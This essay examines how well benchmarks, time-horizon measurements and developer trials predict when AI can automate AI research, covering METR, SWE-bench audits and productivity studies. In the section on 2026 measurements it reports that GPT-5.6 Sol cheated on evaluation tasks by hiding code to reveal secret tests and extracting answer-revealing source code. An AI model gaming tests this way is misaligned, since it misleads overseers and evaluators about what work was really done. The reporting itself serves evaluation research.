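METR also converted the results into time horizons, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR calls this roughly a sevenfold overstatement, but warns that the exact values are unstable because SWE-bench problems cover a narrow range of lengths. Sevenfold is a little under three doublings, or about a year at 4.5 months each. If the factor stays constant, the forecast moves back by that year and the trend is unchanged, but if it grows,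 the delay grows too. Merge rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was much smaller and no longer significant when METR counted only models that were the best at their release.

### Models from 2026

Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better?* objected that METR's study misses a jump in quality that most people noticed around Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

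Some evidence on later models comes from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In June 2026 it published FrontierCode, a benchmark that grades whether a maintainer would approve a change. According to The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026), maintainers of 36 open-source projects built the tasks by hand, and Cognition says each task took more than 40 hours. The maintainers wrote down what they look for in a review and separated faults that would block a merge, including poor performance and changes beyond the task's scope, from lesser ones such as poor readability.

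Code Mala Tang's *Why FrontierCode Reveals Top AI Models Fail at Real-World Code Mergeability* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks, GPT-5.5 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. The same models pass about 70% of SWE-bench problems. The headline of Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026), that 86.6% of AI pull requests fail, is overstated because the figure covers only the hardest tasks. Human scores would also help for comparison, since the maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of the human fixes. The scores suggest that the gap had not closed by mid-2026, but they cannot show whether it was narrower than in METR's study.

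METR points out that its agents could not respond to reviewers, but a chance to revise did not always help, at least for agents of 2025 and earlier. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examines 33,707 real pull requests by agents. Maintainers merged 28.3% instantly, but agents frequently abandoned requests when reviewers gave subjective feedback. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compares five agents and finds that Devin's pull requests were the least likely to be merged, at 43%.

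These figures depend on which jobs people give to agents, and an unmerged pull request is not always a bad one. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 attempted fixes, lists failing tests and incomplete fixes among the reasons, but also bad timing and problems in the project's workflow.

The closest thing here to a measurement of AI on vague work is an informal trial from early 2026, in which an Epoch AI staff member gave AI agents three real jobs. Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with over 40 parameters, working from the original site and its documentation. The new site worked, but many of its predictions were far from the original model's. Claude Opus 4.5 had to turn survey results into an article. After two rounds of feedback, with about forty comments in total, the human writer still preferred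 to start from scratch.

The writer found the article easier than the website but expected AI to master it about a year later, with a 50% chance by late 2028 or early 2029. One reason was that good writing is hard to define, so companies cannot easily measure improvement. This is one person's judgement of three jobs, and AI companies have since released better models. Still, it fits the specification argument, as do the agents that failed to notice missing information on HiL-Bench.

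### Tests that reject correct work

Benchmarks can also make AI look worse than it is, because some tests fail code that works. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, the ones that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

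In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that a correct solution does not need. For one problem in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentions. A correct solution with a different function name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the description left out. One problem in sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests check all of them.

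At least 82 of the 500 problems are therefore close to impossible to solve fairly, and a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. But models could also pass unfairly, by recalling answers from training. Every model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems, so it had seen them in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning for one of them, it recalled release notes that mention a parameter the tests require. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page for tracking scores, now has the label "Flawed".

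OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even a model that solved every sound task would have to pass about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check so little that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers put these at 9.4% of the benchmark, and OpenAI's agents put them at 4.1%.

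METR had checked for overly strict tests and found few. Its maintainers reviewed 31 AI solutions that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and would have accepted a failed solution for only one problem. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding, because OpenAI's engineers looked only at problems that models often fail and asked whether the tests could reject working code. METR's maintainers had to decide whether they would merge a particular solution, which is a higher bar. METR's sample was also small and not random. SWE-bench probably understates how often AI writes code that works and overstates how often it writes code that maintainers want.

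The faults also show why vague work is hard to put into a benchmark. OpenAI points out that the problems come from long exchanges between maintainers and contributors, so the description, code and tests don't always match. In the pylint example, a human contributor could have asked what to call the function. A model can't ask, so to be fair the benchmark's builders have to put the name in the description or drop the problem. Either correction makes the score more accurate but the benchmark less like ordinary work. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks from scratch. It also praises GDPval, its benchmark of tasks from many professions, which trained reviewers grade at a much higher cost than running a program.

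### Whether the definition answers the objection

titotal (2025) criticised the mathematics of the forecast at length in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of the post, a commenter called akash raised the specification problem. METR's trend comes from fairly clean tasks that a program can mark. If AI does not generalise beyond them, akash wrote, then AI 2027 predicts a weaker kind of superhuman coder that will struggle with open-ended work.

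Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who did not co-write AI 2027, replied that the forecast's superhuman coder "can automate even messy open ended research engineering tasks", so an AI that cannot do them is not yet a superhuman coder. He added that the forecast is meant to allow for the gap between clean tasks and all tasks, though the allowance might be too small.

Greenblatt is right about the definition, which covers all the coding in AI research. This matters because the speedup that AI 2027 assumes after March 2027 comes from a coder that can also do the messy work. AI 2027 agrees that a coder good only at clean tasks would not transform research.

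Including messy work in the milestone's definition doesn't show when AI will be able to do it. The forecasters had to account for that difficulty in their dates, with little evidence to go on. In the method based on benchmarks and gaps, they did so mostly through the months allowed for missing feedback, where Lifland and FutureSearch differed by a factor of three. In the time-horizon method, Lifland did so mostly by multiplying his figure of six months of real work by 20.

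METR's sevenfold overstatement fits inside that factor of 20 but leaves a factor of only about three. That remainder has to cover vague requests, which METR did not test, and the fact that the people who set METR's times did not know the code. On METR's own code, this unfamiliarity alone accounted for a factor of at least five, and seven times five is 35. The factors may overlap, and the sevenfold figure comes from one model with one attempt at each problem, but Lifland's allowance still does not look generous. If the right factor were 100 instead of 20, his requirement would be a little over two doublings further away, or about ten months at 4.5 months per doubling.

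Ten months is a modest delay, but the estimate depends on AI improving at messy work as fast as it improves at clean tasks, only later. Newman doubts this because he thinks large projects need skills that smaller ones do not teach. Second Thoughts gives Lifland's answer that, to handle large coding projects at all, AI will have to learn how to approach them and notice when it is on the wrong track, and that this judgement will carry over to more subjective work.

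METR's comparison of models gives Lifland some support. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which SWE-bench's tests do not measure. But better style falls far short of the judgement Newman needed at Scalyr.

Some of the standards in these studies may also matter less for an AI company. METR suggests that AI might need less documentation than people because it has more memorised knowledge and a better short-term memory, though METR thinks this is somewhat unlikely to make the standards unimportant. The code for many experiments runs a few times and then nobody looks at it again, so a maintainer's standards would be too strict for it. Those standards matter much more for the shared training program, which hundreds of experiments depend on.

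The definition also makes it harder to recognise a superhuman coder. An AI could pass 1.5 on RE-Bench on schedule, reach the time horizon that Jurkovic or Lifland asked for, and still not meet the definition because the AI needs a clear description of every job. This problem affects the AI Futures Project's newer milestone, the automated coder, less because that milestone depends on whether a company would choose its engineers or its AI. A company whose engineers spent their time turning vague requests into instructions that its AI could follow would probably keep the engineers, however well the AI scored.

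## How reliable an automated researcher must be

A company would also have to keep its engineers if somebody had to catch the AI's mistakes. AI 2027's forecast sets the threshold for a superhuman coder at 80% success, so an AI could fail at one long project in five and still qualify. Critics think that threshold is far too low for an agent that works alone.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to prepare, run and write up an experiment, and gets each step right 99% of the time. If one wrong step spoils the result and the steps are independent, the whole job succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. In *OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher*, Doug Downey of the Allen Institute for AI applies this argument to research, which he says is often a chain of steps where one bad step can ruin the outcome. METR's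 *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found that agents often seemed to have the skills for single steps but to struggle more with stringing many together.

People make mistakes too, but they notice most of them, so they can still finish long projects. The table holds the error rate at 1% per step and varies only the share of errors that the agent catches and repairs.

| Errors caught | Steps that do lasting harm | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
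|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100 | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% |

An agent that goes from catching 90% of its errors to catching 99% can do tasks ten times as long with the same success rate. Lifland gives a similar reason for expecting time horizons to grow faster and faster. He told AXRP that noticing and correcting mistakes may be one of the biggest parts of working through long tasks, along with breaking down a problem and changing approach when one fails. These skills help with tasks of every length, so he thinks an AI needs fewer new skills to get from a 100-year task to a 500-year task than from a one-minute task to a five-minute one.

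Whether he is right depends on how hard it is to catch the last few errors. If the share of errors that an agent catches rises by the same number of percentage points each month, its horizon grows ever faster and has no limit once the agent catches them all. If halving the share of uncaught errors takes as long from 2% to 1% as from 20% to 10%, the horizon doubles at a constant rate and stays finite.

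Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the self-driving AI team at Tesla, expects something like the second pattern. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called it a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and each further nine, to 99% and then 99.9%, takes about as much work as the first. He thought his team at Tesla got through two or three nines in about five years. He also thought software resembles driving, because one mistake in important code can do great damage.

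An agent can only fix an error if there is some sign of it. A crash is easy to notice. But if a filter deletes the wrong documents, the model still trains normally and ends up slightly worse, and the team may conclude that the idea behind the filter was bad.

Even a few silent errors can do a lot of damage in research, because most ideas fail. Suppose a team tests 100 ideas, of which 5 really work, and hidden bugs make 5% of the useless ones look good. The team will see about ten successes, and nearly half of them will be due to bugs.

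### The curve METR fits

METR measures how success falls with the length of the whole task, without counting steps. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs each agent six times on every task, about 1,000 runs in all, and reviews suspicious runs for cheating. It then fits a curve to the results. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so the probability of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

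p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and *s* sets how steeply success falls.

For example, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. METR's exact figures on its older set of tasks were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Fitting the curve to these two points gives an *s* of about 0.58 and success rates of about 71% on one-hour tasks and 43% on eight-hour tasks.

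This is much flatter than independent errors would produce. If Opus 4.5 had the same 50% horizon but a constant chance of going wrong in each minute of work, it would succeed at 87% of one-hour tasks and only 32% of eight-hour ones. It actually fails at more of the short tasks and succeeds at more of the long ones. So besides errors that accumulate over longer tasks, there must be kinds of task it can't do, some of them short.

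METR's data on GPT-5 also show this. Its time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

A recent analysis suggests caution about the exact numbers. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, so getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI 2027's time-horizon method starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which is within this range. A model there can gain several doublings from a small improvement, and later doublings should be harder.

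*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, varied the human task times behind METR's chart. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change every horizon by a factor of 2.3, and counting failed human attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, the doubling time could be wrong too, but the post did not test this.

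### How high the bar should be

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objects that METR's best-known chart counts a model as able to do tasks of a given length even if it fails half of them. Employers would not trust important work to someone who failed that often.

Requiring higher reliability delays every date on the chart. For Opus 4.5, the 80% horizon is about an eleventh of the 50% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings, or 15 months at the 4.5 months per doubling that AI 2027 assumed. METR replies that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and expects horizons at higher reliability to follow similar trends. Taken literally, Opus 4.5's curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could ruin the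 measurement.

The same curve can be used to estimate how long each of Karpathy's nines would take. For tasks of a fixed length, each tenfold cut in the failure rate requires a horizon about 50 times as long, which is 5.7 doublings. At 4.5 months per doubling, each nine takes a little over two years, close to the pace he describes at Tesla. The match is partly luck, since METR has too few tasks to show how the curve behaves near 99% reliability. But the calculation shows that steady doubling of time horizons is consistent with slow progress through the nines.

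AI 2027's bar is already higher than the one Marcus objects to. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 80% as a compromise, partly because METR reports it, and called it highly uncertain. They argued that a figure somewhat below 50% would do if an AI's skills were as well-rounded as those of a human workforce. Today's AIs are much more uneven. One that succeeds at 40% of tasks within human cost and speed would probably reach only 45% to 50% if given ten times as long, so it might need a bar of 90% or more. Lifland and Jurkovic expected a superhuman coder to be less uneven because it would be good at planning and correcting mistakes.

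The choice matters because a superhuman coder would do so much work. Thirty agents at 30 times the speed would do 900 days' worth of work a day for each engineer, or about seven of the six-month projects that Lifland had in mind. At 80% success, one or two of the seven would be wrong every day, and the engineer would not know which. If the agents did day-long jobs instead, and their success rate changed as slowly with job length as Opus 4.5's does, they would succeed about 98.5% of the time, which still leaves 13 failures a day. The 80% bar is high enough only if the agents find almost all of their own failures, or if the company can tolerate the failures.

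### Measurements from 2026

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It gave the model a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure longer horizons. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam gives the model's 80% horizon as about 4 hours.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to measure because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic agent program. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that gave away the answer. METR (2026) calculated its 50% horizon in three ways:

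- 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule (95% interval: 5 to 40 hours)
- 71 hours if METR discards the runs with cheating (13 to 11,400 hours)
- over 270 hours if cheating counts as success

METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, or more than four and a half doublings, so how METR scores cheating can shift the result by more than a year and a half of progress on the trend.

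METR usually counts cheating as failure, which is the right rule for an automated researcher. An agent that steals the answer has not done the experiment, and it is worse than an agent that crashes because its result looks like a success.

In METR's further update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues write that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that METR included much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff reportedly considered none of them useful. This account is second-hand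 and may simplify a more graded verdict.

### OpenAI's research agents

Benchmarks can only estimate how often an agent fails at real work, but OpenAI has begun to measure it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still choose the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

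OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks its researchers gave them, excluding uncertain cases. Success rates generally rose between January and July. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. Agents that need this kind of help can be useful as interns, but they would be poorly suited to working in the thousands when nobody has time to watch them.

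The *Research acceleration* update that OpenAI published in November counts what agents complete on their own:

| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI warns that part of the gain may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegate (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas*, 2026). The October figures are slightly below METR's curve for Opus 4.5, a model almost a year older. That curve gives 53% to 63% for tasks of two to four hours and 43% to 53% for tasks of four to eight hours.

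Naam argues from such figures that forecasts like AI 2027 badly overstate what AI can do. He puts the 80% horizon on real research tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward from the raw data to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He estimates that horizons on METR's scale were 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google, and that the original AI 2027 scenario overstated real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

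Some of that gap comes from a difference in units, as Naam acknowledges. METR times people who are new to the code. On METR's own code, such people took 5 to 18 times as long as people who knew it, which would turn 16 minutes into between 80 minutes and 5 hours. Lifland's factor of 20 already allowed for this. If the true factor is 33, his requirement is less than one doubling further away.

Naam's other claim is more damaging to the forecast. He says OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts, so the gap is widening. OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check. A curve of METR's shape drawn through the two March figures, with each band at its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. The same method gives about 2 hours 13 minutes for October. That is a doubling every five months, close to what AI 2027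 assumed. But the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, a doubling every year and a half or so.

The second result is fragile, because it extends the curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes, and seven months is a short time. But it agrees with Naam, and it has at least two possible explanations. One is that the success curve flattens as AI gets better at long tasks, which would be a good sign for the forecast. Lifland expected this, though he told AXRP that METR's data might not show it yet. Another is that agents fail at some share of tasks for reasons unrelated to length, such as unclear requests, and that this share is shrinking slowly.

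Going from 16-minute tasks to six-month projects at 80% success requires about 12 doublings. That would take five years at five months per doubling and nearly two decades at the slower rate. An AI company that could accept 50% success would be much closer to automating six-month projects.

OpenAI's researchers already value agents that fail often. In a survey, the median respondent would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. METR's November study of Anthropic found that the pace of progress there had about doubled while people remained in control, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. So agents can help a great deal well before they are reliable, but only because people check the work. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research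 tasks*, even work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

### Many attempts and a check

One counterargument is that an AI company can tolerate failed attempts. Agents are cheap, so it can run the same job many times and keep the attempt that works. If each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, at least one of five succeeds 97% of the time.

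GPT-5's attempts at the same task were far from independent. On tasks of around its own horizon, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repetition helps only with the mixed third. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on those, one attempt at a random task succeeds 50% of the time, five attempts 66%, and no number of attempts gets past 67%. Lifland and Jurkovic's guess that ten times as long would raise an AI's success rate from 40% to at most 50% reflects the same pattern. Different models or much better prompts might get past this limit, because they need not fail at the same tasks.

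The company also has to recognise the good attempt. It can do this on RE-Bench because a program scores every attempt. In METR's *AI R&D Evaluation Report*, which used best-of-K scores, every agent beat the human experts with two hours each, but the experts gained more from extra time. Some AI research work is similar. If the job is to make a training program faster without changing its results, the company can find the best of 50 attempts by timing each one and comparing its outputs with the original program's.

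Tests are a weaker check for most other code. A company that ran more attempts and kept one that passed would get a passing solution more often, but maintainers like those in METR's SWE-bench study would still reject about half of what it kept. More attempts can even make the results worse if some cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, because an attempt that reads the hidden tests always passes.

In OpenAI's breakdown by type of work, agents did not consistently do better where results are easier to check. They did well at monitoring training runs (79%), where a crash or a rising error is easy to see. But they managed only 25% when writing the code that runs finished models, although a company can test that code for speed and correctness. TechRadar reports 69% for communication and 58% for analysis, which are hard to grade. The tasks may differ in length, and the classifier may miss failures in a written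 summary that a test would expose in code.

Repeating experiments works best where successes are rare and a repeat takes little compute. In the example of 100 ideas, the team could have a second agent write new code for each of the ten apparent successes and run them again. If the second agent makes its mistakes independently, with a bug in one experiment in 20, these ten extra runs would remove nearly all the false successes. A bug may also have hidden a good idea among the 90 apparent failures, but checking those too would nearly double the number of experiments. It would also use chips that the company needs for its next ideas, and a company with much faster coders would run short of chips sooner.

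## What randomized trials of AI-assisted developers found

Until AI agents can catch their own mistakes, people have to check the agents' work, which uses up some of the time AI saves. AI 2027's forecast depends on how much time AI still saves after this checking, because it assumes that AI speeds up research well before the superhuman coder arrives. Developers who use AI tend to believe it makes them much faster, and METR tested this belief by timing them.

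### The 2025 trial

METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025 and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). It recruited 16 experienced developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

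Each developer listed jobs their project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, and split up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it. METR then tossed a simulated coin for each job to decide whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 jobs, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. They submitted each change to the project's normal review, made the corrections reviewers asked for, and reported how long they worked before and after the review.

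Listing the jobs first avoids a weakness in earlier field studies, which counted lines of code or pull requests. AI can raise both counts without anyone getting more done, because it may write wordier code or make it easy to split one change into several. Other earlier experiments gave everyone the same task, but an artificial one. In one, developers wrote a very basic web server and finished 56% faster with AI.

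METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The last column converts each change in time into uplift.

| | Time per job with AI allowed | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 1.64 |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 1.61 |
| Developers' forecast before the work | 24% less | 1.32 |
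| Developers' estimate after the work | 20% less | 1.25 |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84 |

With an uplift of 0.84, a developer needs almost six days with AI for work that would otherwise take five. The 95% confidence interval for the extra time runs from 2% to 39%, so the trial is decent evidence that AI did not speed these developers up, but it gives only a rough estimate of how much AI slowed them down. The raw difference in average times was larger, at 34%. The jobs done with AI were slightly harder by the developers' own earlier forecasts, and METR corrected for this.

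### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent more of it writing prompts, waiting for the AI and checking its output, and they were idle a little more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they made major changes to clean up its code.

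The researchers examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

- Developers were too optimistic about AI, which may have led them to use it where it did not help.
- They knew their projects very well, and AI slowed them down more on the jobs they knew best.
- The projects were large and complex, and developers said AI did worse in such code.
- The AI was unreliable, and developers spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output.
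- The AI lacked unwritten knowledge that the developers had about their projects.

The study found evidence against six other possible explanations for the slowdown. For example, developers mostly used the best models available, and they used AI when it was forbidden in only three of 54 recorded cases. Different ways of calculating the result also gave a similar slowdown.

The other nine remain unclear, including whether the developers were slowed because they did not know how to use AI well, a common objection. Only 44% had used Cursor before, but those who had were slowed by a similar amount, and nobody clearly improved over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. Kwa, a METR researcher writing in his own name (2026), still attributes the gap between the developers' beliefs and the measurements partly to inexperience with AI. With 16 developers, the trial is too small to settle this, and Becker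 and colleagues warn against relying on any single comparison between subgroups.

They also warn against applying the result to other kinds of work, and say it is consistent with large speedups on small new projects and in unfamiliar code. They expected more reliable AI to help even in their own setting, perhaps soon.

The trial is therefore fairly comparable to early-2025 work on an AI company's shared training program, but not to writing the short, new code for a typical experiment.

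### Why the second trial failed

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with better tools and more developers, 10 from the first trial and 47 new. The developers submitted over 800 tasks from 143 repositories, but METR (2026) announced in February that the results did not reliably measure how much AI was helping.

The main problem was that more developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to accept the restriction.

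Suppose Ana has ten tasks that each take her two hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six of them but cuts the other four to half an hour each. With AI, she needs 14 hours instead of 20, a saving of 30%. If she submits all ten to a trial, it will find that saving on average. If she leaves out three of the four tasks that AI speeds up, the remaining seven take 12.5 hours with AI and 14 without, so the trial finds a saving of only 11%. If she leaves out all four, it finds none.

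Ben also has ten two-hour tasks, but AI halves the time for all of them, so he declines to take part. Together, Ana and Ben need 24 hours with AI instead of 40, a saving of 40%, but the trial's estimate is still 11% because it doesn't include Ben's tasks.

Randomly assigning each task makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable, but it cannot correct for tasks or people that never entered the trial.

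There were also problems with the tasks that METR did receive. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had been assigned to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers gave up on the longest of these tasks, the remaining ones would make working without AI look faster than it is. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, so they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

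METR's raw estimates are below. The bracketed ranges are confidence intervals.

| Trial | Developers | Time per task with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19% more (2% more to 39% more) |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | 18% less (38% less to 9% more) |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | 4% less (15% less to 9% more) |

Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up these developers in late 2025 and that the true effect is likely larger than the estimates, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The bias has some limit, because only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing. However, the missing developers include those who use AI most, who are probably the most similar to the staff of an AI company.

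METR listed several ways to redesign the trial, each with drawbacks. It could run shorter, better-paid trials so that more people agree to go without AI. It could set fixed tasks, but then the work would no longer be the developers' own. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Developers would then have no reason to hold back particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to join, and the trial would need more participants to detect the same effect.

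### Counting code instead of hours

Studies of company records and public code repositories avoid refusals because nobody has to give up AI. But they lack random assignment, so researchers have to estimate what would have happened without AI, and the output they count may not be what matters.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the researchers regard its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

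Early adopters were opening far more pull requests than non-users even before they had AI, so comparing the two groups would have been misleading. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. With strict controls for company-wide trends, the gain was about 1.5x at the usage the researchers observed, and reaching 2x took roughly nine months of use. The whole company approached its target in the tenth month.

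Pull requests grew larger, so the gain did not come from splitting work into smaller pieces. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of it. Developers gained much more in newer repositories and hardly at all in old ones, which fits the first METR trial, where developers worked in projects about ten years old.

The added burden fell on code reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests. Automated reviews soon covered more pull requests than people did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rate at which the company undid changes stayed flat, which is some evidence that quality held up. The evidence would be stronger if people had still been checking as carefully, since someone has to notice a fault before the company can undo the change.

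Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed work further towards a finished product. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools. They compared each new user of a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when that developer was less likely to be using AI privately. After developers had adopted autocomplete, then agents that work alongside them, and then agents that work on their own, their output had risen by these multiples:

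| Output | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows. The elasticity measures how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero it cannot do so at all, and well above 1 it does so easily.

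A single stage shows how restrictive 0.25 is. Let *A* be the AI's output and *H* the human effort, both starting at 1 and equally important. The standard formula for output *Y* is then

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If AI output *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays at 1, total output rises to only 1.24. Even unlimited AI output would raise it to no more than 1.26. The equal weights are for simplicity, and the researchers' model combines several such stages, but the result is close to the 1.3 they found for releases.

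Some of the decline may occur because teams often publish on a schedule, so a version that contains three times as many changes still counts as one release. The researchers' app store data avoid this problem by measuring use. The number of new apps in the Apple, Google Play and Chrome stores has risen since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of these stores or on the software site SourceForge. The researchers cannot tell whether the additional apps are poor or people have not found them yet.

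| Study | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| METR's trials | Hours developers spend on work they had already chosen | Tasks and people that will not go without AI, and the time of reviewers |
| He and colleagues | Pull requests per developer | How useful each change is, and what else reviewers could have done |
| Demirer and colleagues | Public code, releases, and use of apps | Software for internal use, which is most of what an AI company's researchers write, and most differences in quality |

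None of these results measures research. A slow launch in an app store hardly matters to a company that uses its code itself. The extra work for reviewers matters much more, because people at an AI company also have to check code. But a superhuman coder would take over that checking too, so Demirer and colleagues' figure of 1.3 is a poor guide to what happens after one arrives. It is more relevant to the period before, while people still do the last steps.

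### What developers believe about their own speed

The tools from early 2025 are long out of date, but the finding that developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed may last longer. After weeks of work on real tasks, they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, when it had increased it by 19%. Yet they were fairly good at forecasting which tasks would take longer, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times.

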